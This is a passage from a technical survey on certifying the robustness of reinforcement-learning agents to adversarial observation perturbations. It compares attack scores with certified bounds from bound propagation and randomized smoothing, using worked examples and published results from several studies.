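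A smaller budget delays the problem but doesn't remove it. If the adversary can shift each observation by only 1/255, V* rises to 9.96 and the boxes certify 6.03. The guaranteed reward is zero from the eighth step onwards, so if the task lasted 1,000 steps, the certified return would still be 6.03, while V* would be about 996.

Yang and colleagues certified their robot controllers against a small budget of 1/255, although they had trained them with budgets 13 to 19 times larger. Even so, CAROL's certified returns were no longer good at 10 steps for Ant or 20 steps for HalfCheetah, while a full episode of either task can last 1,000 steps. They attribute the decline partly to the boxes and partly to the adversary, whose real influence also accumulates. Only the decline caused by the boxes is part of the certificate gap.

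### The convex relaxation barrier

Bound propagation loses information in a similar way inside a single network. In the two-neuron network used earlier to explain it, the true margin was 0.2, but the best linear bounds without splitting gave −0.3. The tightest convex region around one ReLU is a triangle, bounded below by the ReLU itself and above by the line joining its two end points. At x = 0, these triangles allow the first neuron to output 0 and the second to output 1.5, although the second really outputs 1, so the margin comes out as 1.2 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.3.

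In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked whether this limit mattered in practice. They showed that many fast verifiers of the time approximated the same problem, in which each nonlinear layer is replaced by the tightest convex region around it. If those verifiers were weak only because their approximations were crude, solving the problem exactly would remove the weakness. The team used more than 22 CPU-years to solve it exactly for image classifiers.

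Solving the relaxation exactly only slightly raised the proved lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer, compared with an existing fast method. The smallest perturbation that a PGD attack found was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than this bound. Weak attacks could account for some of that gap, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the relaxation also certified a much smaller share of images than an exact verifier did.

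Later verifiers got past the barrier in several ways. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) still treats one neuron at a time but tracks its inputs separately instead of using only their sum. Take a neuron that outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the sum and the output are both 0. The triangle relaxation uses only the sum and its range, −2 to 2, so it allows an output of up to 1 at this point. The tighter relaxation also requires the output to be at most x₁ + 1 and at most x₂ + 1. Here x₂ + 1 is 0, so the output must be 0.

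Describing a neuron with many inputs can take exponentially many of these inequalities, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found how to pick the most useful one in time proportional to the number of inputs. Their fast method certified more images than any method limited by the barrier could, with a modest increase in computation. It wouldn't help with the two-neuron network, because each neuron there has a single input, which makes the tighter region the same triangle.

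Other methods analyse several neurons jointly, or split the problem into cases, as the leading tools in the 2026 verification competition do. These methods have largely overcome the barrier for a single decision by a small controller. The barrier still matters for whole episodes, because a prover has to pass the set of possible states through the policy and the model many times, and splitting at every step multiplies the number of cases.

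### Long episodes

Smoothing avoids boxes, but its guarantees also weaken as episodes get longer. Suppose an agent adds noise with σ = 0.2 to every observation and succeeds in 95% of episodes without an attack. The adversary can change each observation by up to 0.02 in ℓ2 norm, so the changes over H steps have a combined ℓ2 norm of up to 0.02√H. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues then gives the following guarantees.

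| Steps | Combined budget | Budget divided by σ | Guaranteed chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 3.2 | 0.06 |

To keep the guarantee at 0.74 for 1,000 steps, the evaluator would have to reduce the per-step budget to about 0.006 or raise σ to 0.63. The extra noise from a larger σ would probably lower the 95% figure.

A square root grows far more slowly than a quantity that doubles at every step, but the guarantee still falls as the horizon grows, even if the policy becomes no more fragile. In the ten-step example, the worst case would be half the highest possible return at any horizon. A certificate that falls with the horizon is therefore no evidence that V* falls at the same rate.

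### Two meanings of "tight"

Kumar and colleagues call their bound tight, meaning that no higher bound holds for every combination of environment and policy with the same success rate. They prove this with a game that lasts one step. A particular combination can still have a large certificate gap.

An attack can reduce some agents' probability of success to exactly the certified bound. One such agent adds noise to its observation and chooses its action from the first number. If the noisy value is at most σΦ⁻¹(p) above the true one, the agent takes the action that earns the reward. Otherwise it takes another action and earns nothing. Without an attack, it earns the reward with probability p. If an adversary raises the first number by B, the agent earns the reward only when the noise is at most σΦ⁻¹(p) − B, which happens with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ), the certified bound.

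Other policies with the same success rate can be much more robust. The table compares this game with two others, all with a success rate of 95%. The theorem uses only that rate and the ratio of B to σ, so it certifies 0.74 at B = σ and 0.36 at B = 2σ for all three.

| When the agent succeeds | V* at B = σ | Certificate gap | V* at B = 2σ | Certificate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The noise in the first number is below 1.64σ | 0.74 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
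| The noise in the first number is between −1.96σ and 1.96σ | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| At random, whatever the agent observes | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

Agents that behave the same in unattacked episodes can differ in how fragile they are under attack. An evaluator who has seen only unattacked episodes can't tell these agents apart, so any valid lower bound has to hold for the most fragile of them. A higher bound would need more information, such as the network's weights or the environment's rules.

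"Tight" can also mean that a bound is close to V* for one particular policy. Wu and colleagues use the word this way for agents whose certified return equals their return under a PGD attack. If the two results concern the same policy, adversary and quantity, this match proves that both equal V*, apart from sampling error. The one-step game of Kumar and colleagues does not prove that their bound is close to V* for a Pong agent.

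In a version of Pong that ends after one point, the smoothed agent's certified return was higher than an undefended agent's return under an actual attack, but this wasn't true in the full game, which lasts until one player has 21 points. Kumar and colleagues explain that their worst-case environment lets a single perturbation affect every later reward. In Pong, little carries over from one point to the next except the ball's momentum and the paddles' positions, so one perturbation can't do much damage to the whole game.

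Suppose a game has 20 separate rounds, each a copy of the one-step game with a 95% chance of success, and the adversary can use a budget of σ in every round. The bound is exact for each round on its own, and the rounds don't affect each other, so the worst case is 20 × 0.74, or 14.8 wins. The whole-episode certificate ignores that the rounds are separate. It combines the budgets into σ√20, or about 4.5σ, and certifies 12.6 wins even if the evaluator knows the exact distribution of the total wins. The certificate gap is therefore 2.2 wins.

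### Two proofs about one agent

Different proofs can give very different guarantees for the same agent. For the agent with a 95% success rate over 100 steps, the theorem of Kumar and colleagues guarantees a success rate of 0.74, while the mean bound of Wu and colleagues guarantees only 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. At 400 steps, the theorem still guarantees 0.36, but the mean bound is negative and therefore vacuous.

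Wu and colleagues start from the rate at which the average return changes as the adversary shifts the observations. This rate is the average, over the noise, of the return multiplied by the noise in the direction of the shift and divided by σ². Their proof replaces the return with its full possible range for every noise sample. The average size of the noise in one direction is 0.80σ, so the average return can fall by at most 0.80 times that range for each shift of size σ.

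The proof could avoid half of that loss by measuring returns from the middle of their range, so that no return is more than half the range away. This is valid because adding a constant to every return doesn't affect how fast the average changes. The maximum rate would then be 0.40 instead of 0.80, and the guarantee would rise from 0.15 to 0.55.

The rest of the difference arises because the mean bound applies a single maximum rate of decline to every agent and over the entire shift. A success rate can fall as fast as 0.40 per σ only when it is near 50%. At 95%, it can fall by at most about 0.10 per σ, and this limit rises as the success rate drops toward 50%. The formula with Φ accounts for the changing limit.

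*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for mean returns that also follows the curve. It rescales the mean to between 0 and 1, applies the Φ formula as if the result were a success rate, and then reverses the rescaling. The table compares the bounds at B = σ for the 95% agent and for the three-point game from the previous section, where the mean return without an attack is 2.74.

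| Proof | Success rate of 95% | Three-point game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean bound of Wu and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| The same proof, measured from the middle of the range | 0.55 | 1.54 |
| Formula with Φ applied to the rescaled mean | 0.74 | 1.92 |
| Formula with Φ applied to each threshold, then added | 0.74 | 2.09 |

For a yes-or-no outcome, the last two bounds are the same. For other returns, the bound from adding thresholds is at least as tight as the bound on the rescaled mean, because it uses the whole distribution of returns and not just the mean. The threshold bound holds against adversaries that react, so the bound on the rescaled mean, which is never higher, holds against them too.

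All four bounds are valid. A reader who saw only the 0.15 bound might conclude that the agent is fragile, but a different proof using the same unattacked episodes guarantees almost five times as much.

### What 10,000 episodes can establish

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator knows the success rate exactly. In practice, the evaluator estimates it from a sample of episodes, and smoothing certificates are very sensitive to small uncertainties when the rate is near 100%. A true success rate of 100% would give a guarantee of 100% at any budget, but no finite number of episodes can establish that the true rate is 100%.

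The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality bounds the whole distribution of returns at once. With m episodes and 95% confidence, it subtracts √(ln 40 / (2m)) from every estimated probability. For 10,000 episodes the margin is 0.0136, so an agent that succeeds in all of them has a certified success rate of only 0.986.

The exact binomial method applies to a single yes-or-no outcome. If the true success rate were p, the chance of m successes in a row would be pᵐ. The method rules out rates for which this chance is below 5%, which leaves p ≥ 0.05^(1/m), or 0.9997 for 10,000 episodes. The small difference between 0.986 and 0.9997 becomes large once the adversary has a budget of 2σ.

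| Episodes, all successful | Certified rate, DKW | Guarantee at B = 2σ | Certified rate, exact binomial | Guarantee at B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.957 | 0.39 | 0.997 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.986 | 0.58 | 0.9997 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9986 | 0.84 | 0.999997 | 0.99 |

DKW does badly because its margin is the same for a probability of 0.5 as for one of 0.9999, even though probabilities near 1 are much easier to estimate accurately. But the exact method needs a separate bound for each threshold. With 200 thresholds, the number Kumar and colleagues used in CartPole, the guarantee at B = 2σ for an agent that never failed would drop from 0.92 to 0.87, still well above 0.58. In their CartPole tests, they report only slightly better certificates from the exact method. Its advantage is smaller for agents that fail more often.

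At larger budgets, sampling can account for most of the certificate gap. In the game with 20 separate rounds, V* was 14.8 wins and the certificate from exact probabilities was 12.6. With 10,000 sampled episodes and DKW, the certificate drops to about 0.2 wins. Exact binomial bounds for each threshold would raise it to roughly 1.6. Ten thousand episodes are too few to establish the tiny probabilities behind the 12.6 figure, such as the agent winning ten rounds or fewer in only about one in 90 million episodes.

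The percentile bound of Wu and colleagues has a cut-off for the same reason. To guarantee a median return under attack, the evaluator needs a lower limit on a much lower percentile of the returns without an attack. When that percentile is below about 0.03%, even the worst of 10,000 episodes isn't a reliable lower limit, and the method gives no guarantee. For the median, this happens once the budget for the whole episode exceeds 3.4σ, which is at about 1,180 steps with a per-step budget of 0.02 and σ = 0.2.

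Running more episodes reduces this part of the gap but takes more computing time. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a full game of Pong took about four seconds, so 10,000 games took 11 to 13 hours. A million games would take more than six weeks on the same graphics processor.

### Policies that are easier to certify

The gap between the certified return and the worst-case return depends on the policy as well as the proof. If training penalises a low certified return, it can reduce the penalty by making the policy more robust, easier to analyse, or both.

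The ten-step example can separate the two effects with a gentler policy that subtracts only a tenth of what it observes. The next state is then 0.9s − 0.1e, so an observation error of 0.5 moves the state by only 0.05. The boxes are still wider than the true range of states, but each step multiplies their existing width by 1.1 instead of 2.

| Policy | Clean return | V* | Certified return from boxes | Certificate gap |
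|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the full observation | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Subtracts a tenth of it | 10 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 1.7 |

The certified return rises by 5.7. Slightly more than half of that increase is added robustness, meaning a higher V*, and the rest comes from a smaller gap between V* and the certified return.

The gentler policy does equally well without an attack only because the state starts at zero. If the state starts at 1, the original policy still earns 10 because it brings the state to zero in one step, while the gentler one moves it toward zero slowly and earns 4.1. Training against a certifier can therefore reduce clean return when a good policy has to react strongly to its observations.

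In neural networks, much of the gain can come from the ReLUs. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout the permitted range is linear there, so linear bounds on it are exact. Only ReLUs whose input can change sign add error or require a split. Salman and colleagues note that an exact verifier is fast on networks trained with this kind of relaxation and much slower on normally trained ones, so the training also makes networks easier to analyse for verifiers that don't use the relaxation.

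Yang and colleagues found that CAROL, which trains a policy against a certifier, had the highest certified returns in all four of their robot tasks. Their comparison included SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, which limit the harm at a single step but not over an episode. CAROL might have had an unfair advantage because it trains its policy together with the model that later certifies it, so the researchers trained five separate models on data from other policies and certified every agent with those. CAROL's certified returns fell slightly but remained the highest.

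Training for a smoothing certificate, by contrast, can raise the guarantee only by improving the network's results under noise, because the formula uses nothing else about the network. At B = 2σ, increasing the success rate from 95% to 99% raises the guarantee from 0.36 to 0.63. It also reduces the largest possible gap between the guarantee and V* from 0.59 to 0.36, because V* can't be higher than the attack-free success rate.

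Wang and colleagues designed their training method, CAMP, to achieve this improvement in agents with discrete actions. It penalises the network whenever its highest Q-value exceeds the second highest by less than a set amount. A larger gap makes noise less likely to change the action. Adding the penalty to ordinary Q-learning made the network overestimate its Q-values, so they train two networks. A reference network learns the Q-values in the usual way, and a second network, which they certify, learns to imitate its actions while widening the gap. The certified mean return was up to twice that of agents trained only with added noise.

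## When the two results describe different things

The true worst case lies between a reward under attack and a certified bound only if both concern the same policy, adversary and quantity. Published results often differ in several of these at once. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues used PGD to attack their defended agent, RADIAL-DQN, in Freeway, changing each pixel by up to 3 of 255 brightness levels. The agent still scored 33.4 on average. Wu and colleagues certify a return of at least 2 for RADIAL-DQN in Freeway, against a budget that includes this attack if it applies to the agent's 84 by 84 input.

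The two scores behind the difference of 31 measure different things. The attack score covers whole games, while the certificate covers 200 steps, for which Wu and colleagues certify a score of only 3 for SA-DQN even against a tiny attack budget. The certificate also applies to an agent that averages its Q-values over noisy copies of each observation, and it holds for one starting state and one sequence of random events. The two teams may not have tested the same weights, because Wu and colleagues took theirs from an earlier code release. The attack score of 33.4 is still an upper limit on the plain network's worst-case score in a whole game, but the certificate doesn't rule out a worst case of 0 for that network.

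### One name, several policies

A smoothed policy and its base policy can have very different worst cases. Suppose an agent makes one decision after observing a single number, whose true value is 0. Its network picks an action that earns 1, unless the observed number lies between 0.30 and 0.31, in which case the action earns 0. An adversary that can shift the number by up to 0.5 can therefore reduce the return to 0. If the agent first adds noise with σ = 0.5, the number rarely lands in that narrow range, and the agent earns 1 with probability 0.993 when there is no attack. Kumar and colleagues' theorem then guarantees an expected return of at least 0.93 against the same adversary.

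This certified bound is far above the reward under attack, which would be impossible for a single policy. Both results are correct because they describe different policies. V* is 0 for the plain network and 0.99 for the smoothed agent.

An attack result applies to the policy that runs during the attack. If the smoothed agent receives the false observations, the result is a valid upper limit for that agent, even if the attack ignores the noise when computing those observations.

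Kumar and colleagues deliberately compare different policies. They call some of their certificates non-vacuous because the smoothed agent's certified return is higher than what an undefended agent earned under attack. This comparison shows that the smoothed agent is more robust than the undefended one, but it doesn't measure the smoothed agent's certificate gap. By their standard, a bound well above the lowest possible return can still be vacuous.

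Smoothed agents also differ from one another. Policy Smoothing and the mean and percentile bounds of Wu and colleagues apply to an agent that acts on one noisy copy of each observation, while the certified radius and the tree search apply to one that averages Q-values over 10,000 copies. If the best action has a clear lead on 90% of the copies and trails only slightly on the rest, the averaging agent takes it almost every time, while the single-copy agent takes a worse action at one step in ten. Wu and colleagues find that the tree search gives the tightest of their bounds, but this compares different agents and, in the Atari games, different horizons, with 200 steps for the tree search and 500 for the other bounds.

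The number of copies is also part of the policy. Wu and colleagues' agent needed 2 to 9 seconds per decision to process 10,000 copies. An agent that had to act faster would use fewer copies, so its averages would be less accurate and it could choose different actions from the certified agent.

### Converting one budget into another

Results with different budgets can still be compared if the certificate's budget includes everything the attacker was allowed to do. The expected reward under attack then can't be lower than the certified bound. If the attacker could do something that the certificate doesn't cover, the reward under attack may fall below the bound even if both results are correct.

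Many attacks on Atari agents limit the change to each pixel at each step, which is an ℓ∞ budget. Policy Smoothing limits the ℓ2 size of all the changes in an episode. Suppose an attack may change every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame by 1/255. The frame has 7,056 pixels, so the ℓ2 size of the change can reach

√7,056 × 1/255 = 84/255 ≈ 0.33.

The Freeway episodes that Kumar and colleagues certified last 250 steps, over which the combined size can reach 0.33 × √250, or 5.2. With σ = 0.2, this is 26 times the noise. At that ratio, even an agent that succeeded in all 10,000 unattacked episodes would have a guaranteed success rate below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Raising σ to 5.2 would reduce the ratio to 1, but the noise would then be about five times the full range of a pixel.

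Converted the other way, a typical ℓ2 budget of 0.2 for a whole episode lets the adversary change every pixel at every step by only about 0.04 brightness levels. If pixels must take whole levels, the adversary can change 2,601 of the episode's 1.76 million pixel values by one level each. Kumar and colleagues allow fractions of a level in their own attacks.

Those attacks are designed for a budget that covers the whole episode. Against an agent with discrete actions, they alter a frame only when doing so can cause an action whose Q-value is below the best action's by more than a set threshold. They stop altering the frame as soon as the agent's choice switches, which leaves the rest of the budget for later steps. If the remaining budget is B and the change has size c, √(B² − c²) is left. An ordinary PGD attack with a per-step limit can't carry unused budget forward.

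The tree search of Wu and colleagues loses less in the conversion because its ℓ2 budget applies to each step, which removes the factor of √250. In Freeway, their budget of 1.2 covers any change of up to 3 levels per pixel, since such a change has an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.99.

### Why smoothing struggles with ℓ∞ budgets

Most of this loss would remain even with a better proof of the same kind. Suppose an agent sees one 84 by 84 frame, adds independent noise with σ = 0.2 to each pixel, and succeeds whenever the noisy frame's average brightness is at most one level above the true average. Averaging cancels most of the noise, leaving a standard deviation of 0.2/84, or about 0.6 of a level, so the agent succeeds 95% of the time. An adversary can reduce this to 50% by brightening every pixel by one level, or to 5% by brightening every pixel by two.

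For any agent that succeeds 95% of the time, a proof that uses only the success rate therefore can't guarantee more than 50% success at one level or 5% at two. Other common types of independent noise have the same problem, because they also cancel out when averaged over thousands of pixels. Noise that brightened or darkened all the pixels together would hide a uniform shift, but not a shift that brightens half the pixels and darkens the rest.

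To keep the same guarantee against a fixed change per input, σ must therefore grow with the square root of the number of inputs. The table shows the largest change to each input that keeps the ratio of budget to noise at 1 when σ is 0.2.

| Observation | Numbers | Largest change, one step | Largest change at every step, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Ant robot | 111 | 0.019 | 0.0012 |
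| 84 by 84 grey frame | 7,056 | 0.0024 | 0.00015 |
| 210 by 160 colour frame | 100,800 | 0.0006 | 0.00004 |

Mu and colleagues extend smoothing certificates to ℓ1 budgets on observations and to limits on the number of altered actions, but not to ℓ∞ budgets. Converting an ℓ∞ budget to ℓ1 would require an even larger budget, since changing every pixel in a single frame by one level has an ℓ1 size of 27.7.

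This limit applies only to proofs that rely solely on the outcomes of noisy episodes. Bound propagation handles ℓ∞ budgets naturally because the allowed observations form a box, although its bounds loosen with every layer and step.

### Altering a frame once or at every step

Many agents act on several recent frames, so the threat model must specify whether the adversary can alter a frame again after the agent has first seen it. Policy Smoothing assumes it cannot, because Kumar and colleagues reason that an adversary may control what the agent observes but not what it remembers. Some attacks instead treat the whole stack of frames as a new input at each step and alter all of it.

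This difference can be large. Suppose an agent estimates a ball's speed by subtracting its position in the previous frame from its position in the current one, and the adversary can shift the ball by up to one pixel in either direction. If each shift is permanent, a forward shift makes the ball look faster at one step and slower at the next, because the shifted frame is then the previous one. Over 100 steps, the errors in speed add up to at most 2 pixels. If the adversary can instead choose new shifts for both frames at every step, it can add 2 pixels to the speed each time, for a total of 200.

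A certificate against permanent changes therefore doesn't cover an attack on the whole stack. The ℓ2 conversion also changes. With four frames in the stack, a change of 1/255 per pixel has an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.66 at each step and 10.4 over 250 steps, which is 52 times a σ of 0.2. RADIAL-DQN sees a single frame, so the distinction doesn't apply to it.

### What the certificate measures

Certificates can also differ from attack scores in what they measure.

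| Certified quantity | What the certificate guarantees | Comparable attack result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | The average over many episodes | The average return under attack |
| Percentile | For the median, that at least half of the episodes earn this much | The same percentile under attack |
| Return from one fixed start | The return for one starting state and one sequence of random events | The return under attack with the same start and random events |
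| Unchanged action | The agent acts in this state as it would without an attack | Whether an attack in this state changes the action |
| Bound on a Q-value | A limit on the network's output | The output for an altered observation |

Suppose an agent under the worst-case attack gets a return of 10 in 60% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Its mean return is 6 and its median is 10, so a certified median of 10 is valid even though it is higher than the average return under attack. A certificate of 10 for one fixed start may also be valid, if that start is among the 60% that return 10.

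An action can be certified as unchanged under attack whether it is good or bad. Oikarinen and colleagues report that in Freeway, SA-DQN had a certified action at every step and RADIAL-DQN had one at 99.8% of steps. But without an attack, SA-DQN scored 30.0 and RADIAL-DQN scored 33.2.

Q-values may not be on the same scale as scores. Oikarinen and colleagues clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 during training. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an accurate Q-value therefore cannot exceed 100, while RADIAL-DQN scores about 44,500 in the game RoadRunner.

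### Modified games and learned models

Two results for "Pong" may come from different versions of the game, which can last one point or a full game and can have random events or have them all fixed in advance. In Mountain Car, Kumar and colleagues remove the penalty for using fuel, so the return depends only on whether the car reached the top. Attack scores from the original game include that penalty and are therefore in different units.

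A learned model creates a bigger difference, because CAROL's bounds hold inside such a model while attacks usually run in the simulator. Suppose the certified return in the model is 80 and the reward under attack in the simulator is 100. If the model overstates the worst-case return by 30, V* in the simulator could be as low as 50. Running the attack inside the model as well would give an upper limit that can be compared with the certificate. The remaining difference between model and simulator is a modelling error, which neither a stronger attack nor a better proof would reduce. The same problem arises when an evaluator tests a policy in a simulator and then deploys it on a physical robot.

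### Greedy Worst-Case Reward

Some scores, such as Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC), look like worst-case results but don't bound V* from either side. GWC is the greedy version of the exhaustive search that Oikarinen and colleagues describe. From the actions that bound propagation can't rule out in each state, it takes the one with the lowest value in the true state.

The result can be too high because the network's values don't account for later attacks. In the earlier wrong-door example, where the Q-values were 10, 9 and 10, GWC would choose the stumble and return 9, although V* was 0.

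GWC can also be too low, because bound propagation may fail to rule out actions that no allowed observation causes. In the two-neuron network used to explain bound propagation, the agent always goes left, but interval bounds put the value of left between 1.2 and 3.2 and the value of right between 0 and 3. Because these ranges overlap, GWC is calculated as if the agent could take either action, using the one with the lower value in the true state, which is right. If going left gives a reward of 10 and going right gives 0, GWC is 0 while V* is 10.

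The table shows some of Oikarinen and colleagues' results, averaged over 20 games, with changes to each pixel limited to 1/255. A3C is a training method that learns action probabilities instead of Q-values, so GWC ranks its actions by probability.

| Game and agent | No attack | PGD | GWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, A3C without a defence | 21 | 21 | −21 |
| BankHeist, A3C without a defence | 1,109 | 1,103 | 0.5 |
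| BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,345 |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 |

For SA-DQN in RoadRunner, V* could be anywhere from 0 to about 44,300. A GWC of 0 doesn't show that an attack can reduce the score to 0, because loose bounds could produce the same result. RADIAL's training reduces the overlap between the interval bounds of different actions, so GWC may favour its agents if the evaluator uses the same type of bounds. In the last row, GWC is higher than the score without an attack, but the difference is within sampling error.

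Oikarinen and colleagues checked GWC against the exhaustive search. They asked whether RADIAL-DQN would score its first point in Freeway within 80 frames, using 20 games at each of five budgets. The two methods agreed in every game at three of the budgets and in 37 of 40 games at the other two. GWC overestimated the agent's performance in the remaining three games.

This is good agreement with a lower bound on V*, not with V* itself. Even if both methods reported a failure, the adversary might be unable to cause it. The test was also easy, with a short horizon, a yes-or-no result and an agent whose actions rarely change. A greedy choice has many more chances to miss delayed harm in a full game.

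An evaluator could turn GWC into an ordinary attack, which would give a valid upper limit, by searching at each step for an allowed observation that causes the chosen action and picking another action if the search fails.

### Learned estimates of the worst case

The extra critic in WocaR-RL also produces an estimate of the worst case. As Andam and colleagues describe it, the critic learns to match the target

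r + γ · min Q̲(s′, â),

where Q̲ is the critic's own estimate and the minimum runs over every action â that an adversary could cause in the next state s′. This closely resembles the recursion for V*. For a deterministic policy, the critic would give the exact discounted worst case if the set of actions, the minimum and the network's fit were all exact. If only the set were inexact, and included too many actions, the critic would give a lower bound.

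In practice, all three are approximate. The algorithm looks for the minimum with 50 steps of gradient descent, which can stop too early and leave the target too high. With γ = 0.99, missing the minimum by 0.1 at every time step would raise the estimate by about 10. Bound propagation can include actions that the adversary can't cause, which lowers the estimate. Errors in the network's fit can move it either way.

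An attack can show that a critic's estimate is too high. If the critic predicts a discounted return of 50 from the starting states and an attack reduces the average discounted return to 30, the estimate is at least 20 too high. But if the attack leaves the return at 60, the estimate of 50 could still be too high or too low. The tests of WocaR-RL agents against 2,328 attackers measured the agents' returns, not how close the critic's values are to V*.

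Advis, the training method of Andam and colleagues, estimates the return under attack without a second critic. It calculates how far an adversary could lower the probability of each good action in an ordinary training episode and raise the probability of each bad one. It multiplies the ratios of attacked to original probability along the episode and reweights the return by the product. If an adversary could lower the probability of every action in a 20-step episode from 0.5 to 0.4, the episode's weight would be 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01. These products vary greatly between episodes, so Andam and colleagues use short stretches of each episode and cap some of the weights.

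They describe some of their estimators as unbiased, but this applies to the return under the altered probabilities, not to V*. For a robot, Advis calculates each probability separately, using whichever mean action within the bounds is least favourable. There may be no single false observation that produces all of these probabilities, so the estimate can be too low. Advis also uses returns without an attack to judge whether an action is good, so it can miss harm that depends on later attacks and make the estimate too high.

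## Experiments that measured the same policies both ways

Four studies each ran attacks and computed certificates on the same trained agents, which removes some of the mismatches that arise from comparing one study's attack with another's certificate.

| Study | Certificate | Attack | What matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Tree search from one starting state, over 200 steps in Atari games and 10 in CartPole and Highway | One run of ten-step PGD | Policy, budget and starting state |
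| Kumar and colleagues | Mean return, from 10,000 noisy episodes | PGD that allows for the noise, over 1,000 episodes (250 in Mountain Car) | Policy and budget |
| Wang and colleagues | Mean return, from 10,000 noisy episodes | Two versions of PGD, over 1,000 episodes | Network and type of budget, but perhaps not the noise |
| Yang and colleagues | Box bounds in a learned model, from 25 starting states, with a budget of 1/255 | MAD in the simulator, over 100 episodes, with a budget of 0.05 or 0.075 | Network only |

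None of the four experiments used an attack trained against the agent, such as RS, SA-RL or PA-AD. The attack gap could therefore be large in any of them, so a wide distance between the attack result and the certified guarantee does not by itself mean the proof is poor.

### Where the two results meet

Wu and colleagues tested six agents on Pong and Freeway: an ordinary DQN, one trained with random noise, one trained on PGD attacks, two versions of SA-DQN, and RADIAL-DQN. On CartPole and the highway-driving task, they added CARRL and two others. The return under attack never fell below the certificate, and over a wide range of budgets the tree search and the attack gave exactly the same return. They call the SA-DQN certificates for Freeway "quite tight" even at large budgets.

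When the return under attack equals the certified bound, the two together determine V* for that starting state and budget, at the certificate's stated confidence, even though PGD is a weak attack on smoothed agents.

Some of these matches are easy to get, because when the budget is below every certified radius in the episode, both results equal the clean return whatever attack the evaluator picks. A match is more informative after the return has dropped, because PGD has then lowered it all the way to the certified bound. In CartPole, Wu and colleagues found no gap as long as the budget was not too large, which seems to be the easy case.

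An attack also can't reduce the return much over ten steps of CartPole. An agent that pushed the cart the same way every time would still keep the pole up for at least eight steps, so the return always lies between 8 and 10. The attack and the certificate can therefore differ by at most 2 unless the bound is vacuous.

Freeway is a better test, but its score is coarse. A good agent scores about three points in 200 steps, so an attack that only delays the agent may not change the score.

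The certified scores also depend on σ, the amount of noise that the agent adds.

| Agent in Freeway | Budget per step | Certified score | Certified score with more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 0.001 | 3 (σ = 0.005) | 1 (large σ) |
| RADIAL-DQN | 1.2 | 2 (σ = 0.75) | 1 (σ = 1.0) |
| RADIAL-DQN | 1.5 | 1 (σ = 1.5) | 0 (σ = 4.0) |

The first row suggests a certificate gap. A shift of 0.001 can move an average Q-value by at most 0.08 points on a 100-point scale when σ = 0.5, and by up to 8 points when σ = 0.005, yet the certified score is higher at σ = 0.005. So the adversary can't be lowering the bound at large σ. The noise itself doesn't seem to lower it either, since SA-DQN plays equally well without an attack at any σ up to 4.

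The likely cause is sampling. Noise brings the average Q-values closer together, and the search treats two actions as interchangeable when their averages are within 2.4 points. At large σ, the search probably explores many wrong moves that no adversary with a budget of 0.001 could cause. Using 100 times as many noisy copies would shrink this margin to 0.24 points, but some of the searches already took four to five days.

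In Pong, the search certified a score above zero only for small σ and small budgets. In a game that Wu and colleagues illustrate, the agent had two points after 320 steps, so 200 steps probably cover only one or two points, and one bad branch of the search can lower the bound to zero.

On the highway task, when σ was large, RADIAL-DQN and CARRL earned noticeably more under attack than their certificates guaranteed. Wu and colleagues say that the attack could be too weak or the bound too loose. Both explanations are plausible. Sampling loosens the bound most when σ is large. The attack was a single run of a method that doesn't plan ahead, and the worst outcome in this task, a crash, happens several steps after the wrong lane change.

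### Equal scores under attack, unequal certificates

Wu and colleagues also found agents that had the same return under PGD but very different certificates. This is a reason to certify agents, as they argue, but it doesn't show that the agents differ in robustness. Suppose two agents both earn 3 under attack and have certified returns of 3 and 0. The first has a V* of 3, while the second's V* could be anywhere from 0 to 3, so the two may be equally robust.

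Yang and colleagues' robot controllers show the same pattern. The table gives the average return without an attack, then under MAD. MBPO, the training algorithm on which they built CAROL, has no added defence.

| Robot and attack budget | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,246 → 2,874 | 3,424 → 3,214 | 3,547 → 3,100 | 3,290 → 3,201 |
| Ant, 0.05 | 4,052 → 406 | 5,369 → 5,327 | 4,694 → 4,479 | 5,697 → 5,362 |
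| HalfCheetah, 0.075 | 7,706 → 2,315 | 3,194 → 3,232 | 3,687 → 3,410 | 5,822 → 3,962 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 3,816 → 3,617 | 4,272 → 4,444 | 2,935 → 3,023 | 3,784 → 3,774 |

Under attack, SA-PPO and CAROL performed about equally on Ant and Hopper, and SA-PPO performed much better on Walker2d. But CAROL had the highest certified return on all four robots.

The attack is probably the weaker of the two measurements here. In three of the twelve defended cases, the return was slightly higher under MAD than without it, so the attack exposed no weakness. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that an SA-PPO agent on Ant lost none of its return under MAD but two fifths of it under SA-RL, with a budget three times as large. A learned attack might well show a difference between SA-PPO and CAROL on Ant, in either direction.

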